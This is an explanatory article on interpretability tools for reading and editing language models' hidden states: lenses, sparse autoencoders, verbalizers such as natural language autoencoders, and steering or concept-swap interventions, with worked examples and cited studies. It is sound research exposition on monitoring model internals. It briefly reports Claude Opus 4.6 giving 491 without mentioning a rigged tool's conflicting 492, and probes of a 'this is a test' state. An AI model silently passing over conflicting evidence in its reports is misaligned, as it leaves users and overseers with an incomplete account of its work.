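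The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say "spider" when the state is present with the state's particular use in that prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a little of the "spider" direction in the leg prompt raises the score for "8" by 2 points and leaves the score for "spider" unchanged. A lens built from that prompt would label the direction "8". But questions about legs are rare. If, out of 1,000 passages, the score for "8" rises by 2 points in 10 passages and the score for "spider" rises by 1 point in 300 passages, the average increases are 0.02 and 0.3, and the averaged lens labels the direction "spider". Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the averaged Jacobian is also the best linear fit to the later layers when activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

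Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates, including two-hop questions, arithmetic and rhyming couplets. They counted an intermediate as recovered if it ranked among the top $k$ words at any layer, and repeated the count for a range of $k$. The J-lens did best on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens on two-hop questions was modest. The tuned lens did worst. It recovered almost nothing on the couplets, because the next token at the position the researchers read was a line break.

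Someone reading a new prompt without a known intermediate has to be more careful. The top 10 words at 25 layers and 12 positions make 3,000 entries. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the readings were pure noise, a particular word would appear somewhere about 3% of the time. If any of 20 spider-related words counted as a success, the chance of success would be about 45%. Real readings aren't such simple noise, and a word that ranks first for several layers, as "spiders" did in Gemma 3 4B, is far better evidence than a word that appears once in ninth place.

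In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent readings from about layer 38 to layer 92, then switches to the next word of the model's output. Even within this band, the researchers could not interpret some readings, and they don't know whether these were noise or content they failed to recognize. The J-lens also produces only a list, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model relates them.

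### Three steps of arithmetic

A problem with two intermediate steps is a stricter test than the spider prompt, because a reading can also show the steps in the wrong order. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49 without writing any steps. The textbook method gives 21 for the bracket, then 42, then 49.

The researchers tracked how high the J-lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 at the last position of the prompt. None of the three was present in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose in the ranking together and separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

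The order is informative because a model could reach 49 without computing 21 or 42. It could multiply out the bracket and compute 8 + 34 + 7, or rely on a memorized link from the prompt to "49". The stretch where all three numbers rise together is harder to interpret, since it might just reflect a general tendency to output a number of about this size. The readings alone also don't establish whether 21 and 42 affect the answer, though patching experiments in the same study showed that the states at matching depths do.

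### The J-space and its vocabulary

Multiplying $W_U$ by $J_\ell$ gives a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each row is a direction called the J-lens vector for that token, $v_w$. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a token's score before the softmax is, up to some rescaling, the dot product of this vector and the activation, $v_w^\top h_\ell$. The J-lens therefore amounts to a linear probe for every token, with directions derived from the model's own sensitivities instead of from labeled examples.

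The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can produce nearly any activation. To get a narrower set, Anthropic's researchers allow only a few vectors at a time and only positive amounts of each. The J-space at layer $\ell$ is the set of activations of the form

$$\sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $S$ is any choice of at most $k$ tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set.

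For the two-number activations from earlier, suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0) for "legs", (0, 1) for "web" and (0.6, 0.8) for "spider", with $k = 1$. The activation (3, 4) lies in the J-space because it is exactly 5 times the "spider" vector. The activation (4, −3) lies outside it. The nearest point in the J-space is (4, 0), which is 4 times the "legs" vector, leaving (0, −3) as the part outside the J-space. Despite its name, the J-space is a collection of separate cones rather than a flat plane or a full space.

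The figure of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. The researchers added J-lens vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until another one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25. Together those vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* warns that this doesn't mean 10% of the model's dimensions, or of its information, is in the J-space.

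Each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, so longer words show up only as fragments, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". To read such words whole, the researchers built a "template lens". They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word without using it, averaged the activations at the point where the word would come next, and subtracted the average for other words. They also gave less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot in general.

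With a list of about 12,700 words, the template lens recovered intermediates of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens got much worse as the words got longer. But in early layers the template lens sometimes gave the answer instead of the intermediate, much like the tuned lens, probably because both lenses get their directions from correlations with upcoming words. The template lens also needs a word list chosen in advance, a restriction avoided by verbalizers, which describe an activation in sentences.

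### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor a word list. It is a small network that turns an activation $x$ into a long list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $f$ sets weak or negative entries to zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

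$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalizes the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are available for the earlier activation (3, 4). An SAE could use 3 of the first and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or 5 of the third, the "spider" feature, for a total of 5. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, so the "spider" feature alone gives the lower loss.

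A sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a list of active features, and a person or another language model names each one from the texts that activate it most. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from an SAE. Because features aren't tied to words, SAEs can also detect states that lenses can't express as words. In Claude, for example, one feature responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

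A feature can look meaningful even when it reflects little that the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input, with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

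A random network can't have learned what a spider is, but it processes the same word consistently, and Heap and colleagues suggest that it preserves much of the structure already in text. An SAE can then produce a tidy feature for the word "legs". However, in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth.

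The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to break up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

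Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which were much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%, even though all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If real activations work similarly, a concept as uncommon as a particular animal could easily be missing from the dictionary.

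A test on activations from real language models compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or held close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

These results cast more doubt on the scores than on every individual feature. An SAE with random directions can still learn which activations should trigger each direction, and Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. For the spider prompt, a useful test would be whether a "spider" feature activates on "the animal that spins webs", which doesn't contain the word "spider", and on other descriptions that don't mention webs. The single-word features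 of a random network could not easily explain activation on all of these descriptions.

### What a successful reading shows

If one of these tools returns "spider" and passes the relevant controls, the activation contains information about the spider in a form that the tool can extract. The presence condition requires slightly more, because the information must be in a form that later layers can use. A linear probe shows that some weighted sum of the activation separates spiders from other animals, but later layers may not compute that sum. The J-lens comes closer to showing that later layers can use the information, because its directions reflect how those layers respond. However, it averages their responses over other texts, and they may respond differently in this prompt.

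## Describing hidden states in sentences

The J-lens's word lists don't show how the model relates the words, but a sentence could. A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in a sentence.

### From borrowed prompts to trained verbalizers

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the model under study (the target). A researcher runs the target on the spider prompt and saves one activation. They then run the copy on a new prompt, such as "The name of the animal is", and replace one of its activations with the saved one. If the saved activation encodes "spider" in a form the copy can use, the copy may finish the sentence with "spider". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) treats the logit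 lens and the tuned lens as special cases of Patchscopes. It also describes the usual scoring method, which is rather generous. Researchers insert the activation at every layer in turn and count a success if any of the resulting texts contains the answer, which allows 32 tries in Llama 3.1 8B.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt also introduced in 2024, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Each training example pairs activations from a conversation with a question whose answer the researchers know from the text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added other training tasks, such as predicting the text around an activation, and called the resulting verbalizers activation oracles. In one demonstration, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the oracle named the word.

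This kind of training needs known answers, and nobody has them for what a model works out silently. The question can also give the answer away, since an oracle asked "Is the model thinking of a spider?" can guess yes.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids both problems by using the activation itself as the answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models and for open models. An NLA consists of a verbalizer, which writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and a reconstructor, which sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Both start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. A training step goes like this:

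1. Collect a batch of activations $h$ from one layer and scale each to length 1.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions $z$ of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a guess $\hat{h}(z)$.
4. Give each description the reward $-\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$, and adjust the verbalizer to make high-scoring descriptions more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer to the originals.

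Suppose an activation from the spider prompt is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from "a riddle about a spider", so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It produces (1, 0) from "a list of insects", so the error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Training therefore favors the spider description.

The loop doesn't work if it starts with a fresh copy of the target, which writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Anthropic's researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a model would be tracking at the end of each, then trained both parts on those guesses. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this starting style. In early runs without this initial training, the text sometimes became gibberish even as reconstruction improved.

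The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6–0.8.

### What reconstruction error measures

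A low error means that the description contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to approximate the activation, not that the description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. "A riddle about a spider in a cookbook" might also lead the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), and the reward would then be the same with or without the cookbook. The verbalizer could even write "ant" for every spider if the reconstructor learned the same convention.

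Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from chance (0) to perfect reconstruction (1), but changing a claim detectably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. In small artificial settings where the correct description was known exactly, all five ordinary training runs produced private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Anthropic's researchers found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt reconstruction.

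Another experiment shows that good reconstruction can be only weakly linked to truth. Researchers trained an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B after a warm start on deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal start, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true, compared with 7.6% after a normal start. The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

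Other NLAs also invent a great deal. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of their claims. This range may overstate invention, because a correct report of something the model had worked out, such as a rhyme it planned to use, could count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs, invention increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's researchers found that it stayed roughly constant for Claude.

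For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 24% of claims about details. Intermediate steps in a calculation are details, so claims about them fall in the less reliable group. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens.

### A verbalizer that works out the step itself

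The target might go directly from "webs" and "legs" to "8" without representing the animal. A verbalizer could still recover the two words from the activation, infer that the animal is a spider, and write that the model is thinking of a spider. This description would sound right and fit the answer, but it would reflect the verbalizer's reasoning instead of the target's. A linear probe can produce a similar error, but it has to learn the link between the words and the animal from examples, while a verbalizer initialized as a copy of the target starts with it.

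*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a related problem called text inversion, in which an oracle decodes the words near an activation and paraphrases them. Several controls help to distinguish reading from inference:

- Give the same language model the prompt and no activation. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA data also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes managed 38%. High scores on such questions are no evidence of reading.
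- Rebuild the prompt from the activations and answer from the rebuilt text alone. This matched the trained verbalizer on most of the same tasks.
- Use facts that only one of the two models knows. When Li and colleagues taught a target about invented people with invented attributes, verbalizers without that knowledge got every question wrong. When they taught only the verbalizer, it gave the "correct" answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the target had no such facts to read. There were at most ten possible answers per question, so luck explains some of this, but probably not 45%.
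- Use problems that the target gets wrong. A verbalizer that reads the target's state should report the faulty working, while one that solves the problem itself will tend to report correct working.
- Alter the activations and keep the prompt fixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed Claude Opus 4.6 toward or away from a state for "this is a test". On all six sets of test prompts, descriptions that mentioned testing became more common after a push toward that state and less common after a push away, even where Claude wrote nothing about being tested.

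### Competition mathematics without written steps

In 2026, researchers asked whether verbalizers can recover the steps of a calculation that a model does silently. They used about 900 competition problems, roughly two thirds from US middle schools and the rest from Hungarian high schools. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, and Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B had to answer immediately. An NLA for each model then described one activation, taken at the last position before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the layers. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description for the model's output, its method, its intermediate values and whether the reasoning led coherently to the output.

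Qwen's descriptions were close to useless. Gemma and Llama answered only 15% and 18% of all the problems correctly, so the results on the 123 easiest problems are more informative. Each model got 45 of those right.

| Share of descriptions that | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention the model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| single it out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
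| hint at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| resemble a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the formula $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$, the intermediate value 14/7 and Gemma's answer, 2, along with stray numbers such as 1.5. The descriptions for a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup a person could buy for a dollar were more typical. Gemma's mentioned candies and a price of 25 cents, and Llama's mentioned 166 divided by 4.

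The large gap between correct and wrong answers is hard to interpret. The models may have done little coherent reasoning on the problems they failed. But a verbalizer that had recovered the problem and the likely output could also produce this gap by filling in the steps itself, which is much easier when the output is correct.

Out of 763 wrong answers from Gemma, only two descriptions identified a mistake that explained the output with reasonable confidence. In one case, Gemma had to find the smallest positive $n$ such that $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to Gemma's activations, Gemma answered 6.

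The controls weaken this evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Across 65 promising cases, edits of this kind corrected 11 answers, while edits taken from a random other problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance may sometimes move Gemma off a wrong answer.

Reconstruction was also too coarse to support claims about individual steps. The researchers varied the price in the soup problem and compared each NLA's reconstructions with the average activation across the variants. For all three NLAs, the average was closer to the actual activations. The reconstructions from Gemma's NLA still reflected the price changes to some extent, but an error larger than the difference between the activations for two prices gives little assurance that a description has captured a calculation based on one of them.

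In another control, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten imitation descriptions for each problem from the problem statement alone. The reconstructor did as well with the best of the ten as with the real description, though it usually did worse with a single imitation. A low reconstruction error therefore can't rule out invented reasoning here.

An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B wrote much cleaner solutions, but they did not reliably reflect Qwen3's own reasoning. When the oracle had activations from the problem text, it produced fluent, correct working about as often when Qwen3's answer was badly wrong as when it was right. Without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, when Qwen3 correctly divided 128 students into 16 teams of eight, the oracle's solution divided 32 people into 4 groups.

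The researchers did not conclude that verbalizers cannot work. The models may have done little silent reasoning worth reporting or not yet settled on an output by the layer under study. The graders agreed almost perfectly about outputs (0.985 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) but much less about intermediate values (0.594) and mistakes (0.517). Better reconstruction might also fix some of the failures. For these open NLAs, though, a plausible chain of reasoning is weak evidence that the model followed it.

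### Descriptions as hypotheses

Verbalizers have been more useful for suggesting what to test. Claude Opus 4.6 once received a sum whose answer was 491, along with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and was reusing that result. Much of the evidence that this intermediate result was real comes from a separate method, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. That method found features for "ends with 91" active while Claude was still processing the question.

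Repeated sampling can filter out some invented answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle for a target model's secret word and got the right answer 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement is less helpful for filtering out answers the verbalizer inferred, because a verbalizer that solves the problem itself may reach the same answer every time.

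*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models. One reconstructs the source text from the activation, and the other answers questions about that text, so a person can inspect what the answer was based on. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. It makes recovering the input text more reliable, but finding a conclusion that the text doesn't state is a different goal.

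Even an accurate description may omit how a state affects the output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviors of language models and tested which edits to the prompt changed them. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of such edits. It did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that this part caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

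## Testing whether the model uses the state

Reading "spider" from a model's internal state with a probe, a lens or a verbalizer does not show whether the model uses that state to produce "8". To find out, researchers perform an intervention, which means they change the state during a forward pass and observe the effect on the output. Because the prompt and weights stay the same, any difference in the output must come from the change to the state.

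### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a state. Suppose "spider" corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1. A researcher measures how much of that direction the activation $h$ contains and subtracts that amount:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

Steering adds some of the direction instead, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The activation (4, 2) scores 4 on the earlier "spider" direction, (0.6, 0.8). Ablation changes the activation to (1.6, −1.2), which scores 0. Steering the original activation with $\alpha = 2$ changes it to (5.2, 3.6), which scores 6. In both cases, the later layers then run as usual on the changed activation.

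Patching brings in an activation from another input. For the spider prompt, it could go like this:

1. Run the model on "The number of legs on the animal that lives in an anthill is", and save the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the spider prompt up to the same layer.
3. Replace the activation at the matching position with the saved one.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the answer is now "6".

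This replaces everything in the activation, including any differences between the two prompts that are unrelated to the animal. A more selective version takes the average activation over many prompts about ants, subtracts the average over many prompts about spiders, and adds the difference to the activation. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common.

Pushing an activation far enough in any direction can disrupt the output, so researchers compare the effect of steering with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, made this comparison for directions that separate activations for one language from activations for another. Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model, wrote almost no Chinese when given a set of English prompts. When Srivastav steered it toward Chinese at layer 18 of 24, 99.4% of the characters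 it wrote were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a change of the same size in a random direction.

Srivastav also ablated the language direction while the model was writing Chinese, setting that part of the activation to its average value instead of zero. Ablation in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters close to its usual 89%, but at the last layer it cut the share to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction helps determine the language, but does not claim that the model has no other way to represent it.

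### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Ablation mainly tests whether the model needs a state. If a researcher removes "spider" at some layer and the model stops answering "8", the model needed that state there to answer this prompt. If the model still answers "8", it may not have used the state, or the state may have contributed without being necessary. The answer can also survive an early ablation because later layers work out the animal again from other information.

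Steering is mainly a test of sufficiency. If adding the "ant" state while the model processes the spider prompt makes it answer "6", then that state is enough to produce the answer, given the rest of the prompt. But this doesn't show that the model ever forms the state on its own, because researchers can push an activation to strengths that never occur naturally, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet.

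Patching can test whether a state is sufficient or necessary for an answer. Copying a "spider" state into a run on the ant prompt shows whether that state is enough to produce "8" there. Copying an "ant" state into a run on the spider prompt shows whether the model still answers "8" without the "spider" state, and later layers still receive a representation of an animal.

Mediation concerns how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular state. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the score for "8" minus the score for "6" when the model runs on prompt $x$ with its animal state set to $m$. The spider prompt $s$ normally produces the state $m_s$, and the ant prompt $a$ produces $m_a$. The total effect of changing the prompt then splits into two parts:

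$$\underbrace{Y(s,m_s)-Y(a,m_a)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Y(s,m_s)-Y(s,m_a)}_{\text{through the state}} + \underbrace{Y(s,m_a)-Y(a,m_a)}_{\text{around the state}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $Y(s,m_s)$ is 6, $Y(a,m_a)$ is −5 and $Y(s,m_a)$ is −3. The total effect is 11, of which 9 passes through the animal state and 2 bypasses it, perhaps through a direct association between "webs" and "8". Replacing the spider state with the ant state on the spider prompt changes the answer to "6", because −3 is below zero. If $Y(s,m_a)$ were 1, then 5 of the 11 points would still pass through the state, but the answer would remain "8". Researchers who record only the top answer would count that swap as a failure.

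Researchers can measure the second part by changing something earlier in the computation while resetting the state to its original value. Any remaining effect must have bypassed the state.

### Swapping one concept for another

For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers wanted an intervention that would replace "spider" with "ant" and leave the rest of the activation alone. They used the J-lens vectors for the two words. Call the vector for the original concept $v_s$ and the vector for its replacement $v_t$. The swap has three steps:

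$$V = [\,v_s \;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

The first step puts the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, $V$. The second multiplies $h$ by the pseudoinverse, $V^\dagger$, to find the coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$, the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to $h$. The third swaps the coordinates and adds the resulting change to the activation.

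Suppose an activation has three numbers, with $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ for "spider", $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "ant" and the activation $h = (3, 0.8, 5)$. The coordinates are 2.4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", because 2.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 0.8, 0). Swapping them gives 1 for "spider" and 2.4 for "ant", so the new activation is $h' = (2.44, 1.92, 5)$. The third number stays at 5 because neither vector has any component there.

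A simple dot product would have given the wrong amounts. The dot product of $h$ with the "ant" vector is 2.44, but most of that comes from the overlap between the two vectors. The pseudoinverse separates the two contributions and gives only 1 unit of "ant" in the activation.

The formula simplifies to

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

so the size of the change depends on how much more of the original concept than of its replacement is present. This has the advantage that "ant" ends up exactly as strong as "spider" was, instead of at a strength the researcher has to guess. It also means that the swap does almost nothing if the "spider" coordinate was small to begin with. The researchers can multiply the change by 2 to make it stronger. In the example, that would bring the "spider" coordinate down to −0.4 and the "ant" coordinate up to 3.8.

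They applied the swap at every token position and in a band of middle layers.

### Animals, rhymes and choices

In the spider prompt, the answer's change from "8" to "6" after the swap to "ant" is good evidence of both dependence and fit. The J-lens vector for "ant" is built from the state's average tendency to make the model say "ant", so the swap should make that word more likely, but nothing in how the vector is built makes "6" more likely. Later layers apparently computed the number of legs for the new animal.

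The study also tested whether the model uses a rhyme it has planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" already appeared in the J-lens readings at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. A vector that simply made the model say "light" wouldn't explain the change from "coming" to "morning", because Claude writes that word before the rhyme. The model seems to have chosen the earlier word to suit the one it planned to end on.

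In another test, Claude read a prompt containing a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. Claude had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the final period of the "happy" prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation", and Claude chose A. In the "sad" prompt it showed "switch" and "change", and Claude chose B. Exchanging these states between the two prompts reversed both choices. The prompt named both strategies, so both could have appeared in the readings, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly.

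These are selected examples. For a more systematic test, the researchers took 50 two-hop questions with known intermediates and replaced each intermediate with a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top output became the answer that matched the replacement. That happened in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along directions from the logit lens and tuned lens succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

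This is a demanding standard. Random disturbance can change a model's answer, as it seemed to do with Gemma on the competition problems, but it is very unlikely to produce the one answer that fits a randomly chosen replacement in more than half of trials.

### The "Frenchness" alternative

The swap could still work for the wrong reason. Because directions overlap, the "spider" vector might contain some of "8" and the "ant" vector some of "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then also partly swap the answers.

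Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) describes a more systematic version of this problem. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic published the review together with commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The review's example is the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model could answer by identifying France and then recalling its capital. But it might instead have a general "Frenchness" direction, which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with one for capitals. The model could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the prompt asks for a capital, and add the two together to get "Paris" without first concluding "France".

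Simple algebra shows why a successful swap doesn't rule this out. If the alternative is right,

$$\text{China} - \text{France} = (\text{Chineseness} + \text{country}) - (\text{Frenchness} + \text{country})$$

$$\text{Beijing} - \text{Paris} = (\text{Chineseness} + \text{capital}) - (\text{Frenchness} + \text{capital})$$

The difference between China and France and the difference between Beijing and Paris both equal Chineseness minus Frenchness. Swapping France for China would therefore make the same kind of change as swapping Paris for Beijing, and either swap would change the answer to "Beijing".

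The algebra also suggests a test. If both swaps make the same change, they should be about equally effective at any given layer. If the model instead computes in stages, swapping the intermediate should work in earlier layers, before the model has used it, and swapping the answer should work in later layers, after the model has computed it. On the questions where Sonnet 4.5's answer had changed, Anthropic's researchers found that the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Nanda notes that the intermediate swap was also significantly more effective than the answer swap in the middle layers, and concludes that the Frenchness explanation is unlikely. The same evidence counts against the simpler idea that the "France" and "Paris" vectors happen to overlap.

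This is a good argument, but it assumes that the J-lens finds the directions for countries and capitals about equally well in those layers. If its "Paris" vector were much less accurate there, the answer swap would look weak even if the model used Frenchness. The alternative explanation also fits the spider prompt less naturally, since "8" is equally the answer for an octopus.

The result did not carry over to Qwen 3.6 27B. When Nanda and two collaborators repeated the experiments on that model, swapping intermediates changed answers to two-hop questions, but swapping the answers themselves always worked better. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, for which something like the Frenchness account may be true. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments also failed to replicate, which Nanda thinks could reflect mistakes in the replication or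 a less capable model. Tests in which the intermediate was in a different language from the answer did replicate. The layer evidence therefore supports staged computation in Claude on Anthropic's questions, but researchers have to check it again for other models and question sets.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides further outside evidence, though it is weak. The paper tested J-lens interventions on the language model Minerva-7B, using prompts that presuppose something false. The targeted intervention corrected 11 answers, while interventions along a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word and the direction for the true word corrected none. But the automatic scoring also counted as corrected some answers that had been right all along, and some that remained false or got worse. The paper concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading states, not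 for changing them.

### One number in two places

Arithmetic allows a test that a hidden copy of the answer would struggle to pass. Anthropic's researchers used the earlier sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and put the same number, 63, in place of each intermediate (21 and 42) in Sonnet 4.5. If later layers really compute with the number they receive, the two swaps should give different answers:

| Swap | Remaining calculation | Answer the swap favored |
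|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |

Both swaps raised the expected answer from a negligible probability to the top of the model's predictions. A "63" vector that merely contained some of "70" would have pushed the model toward 70 in both cases.

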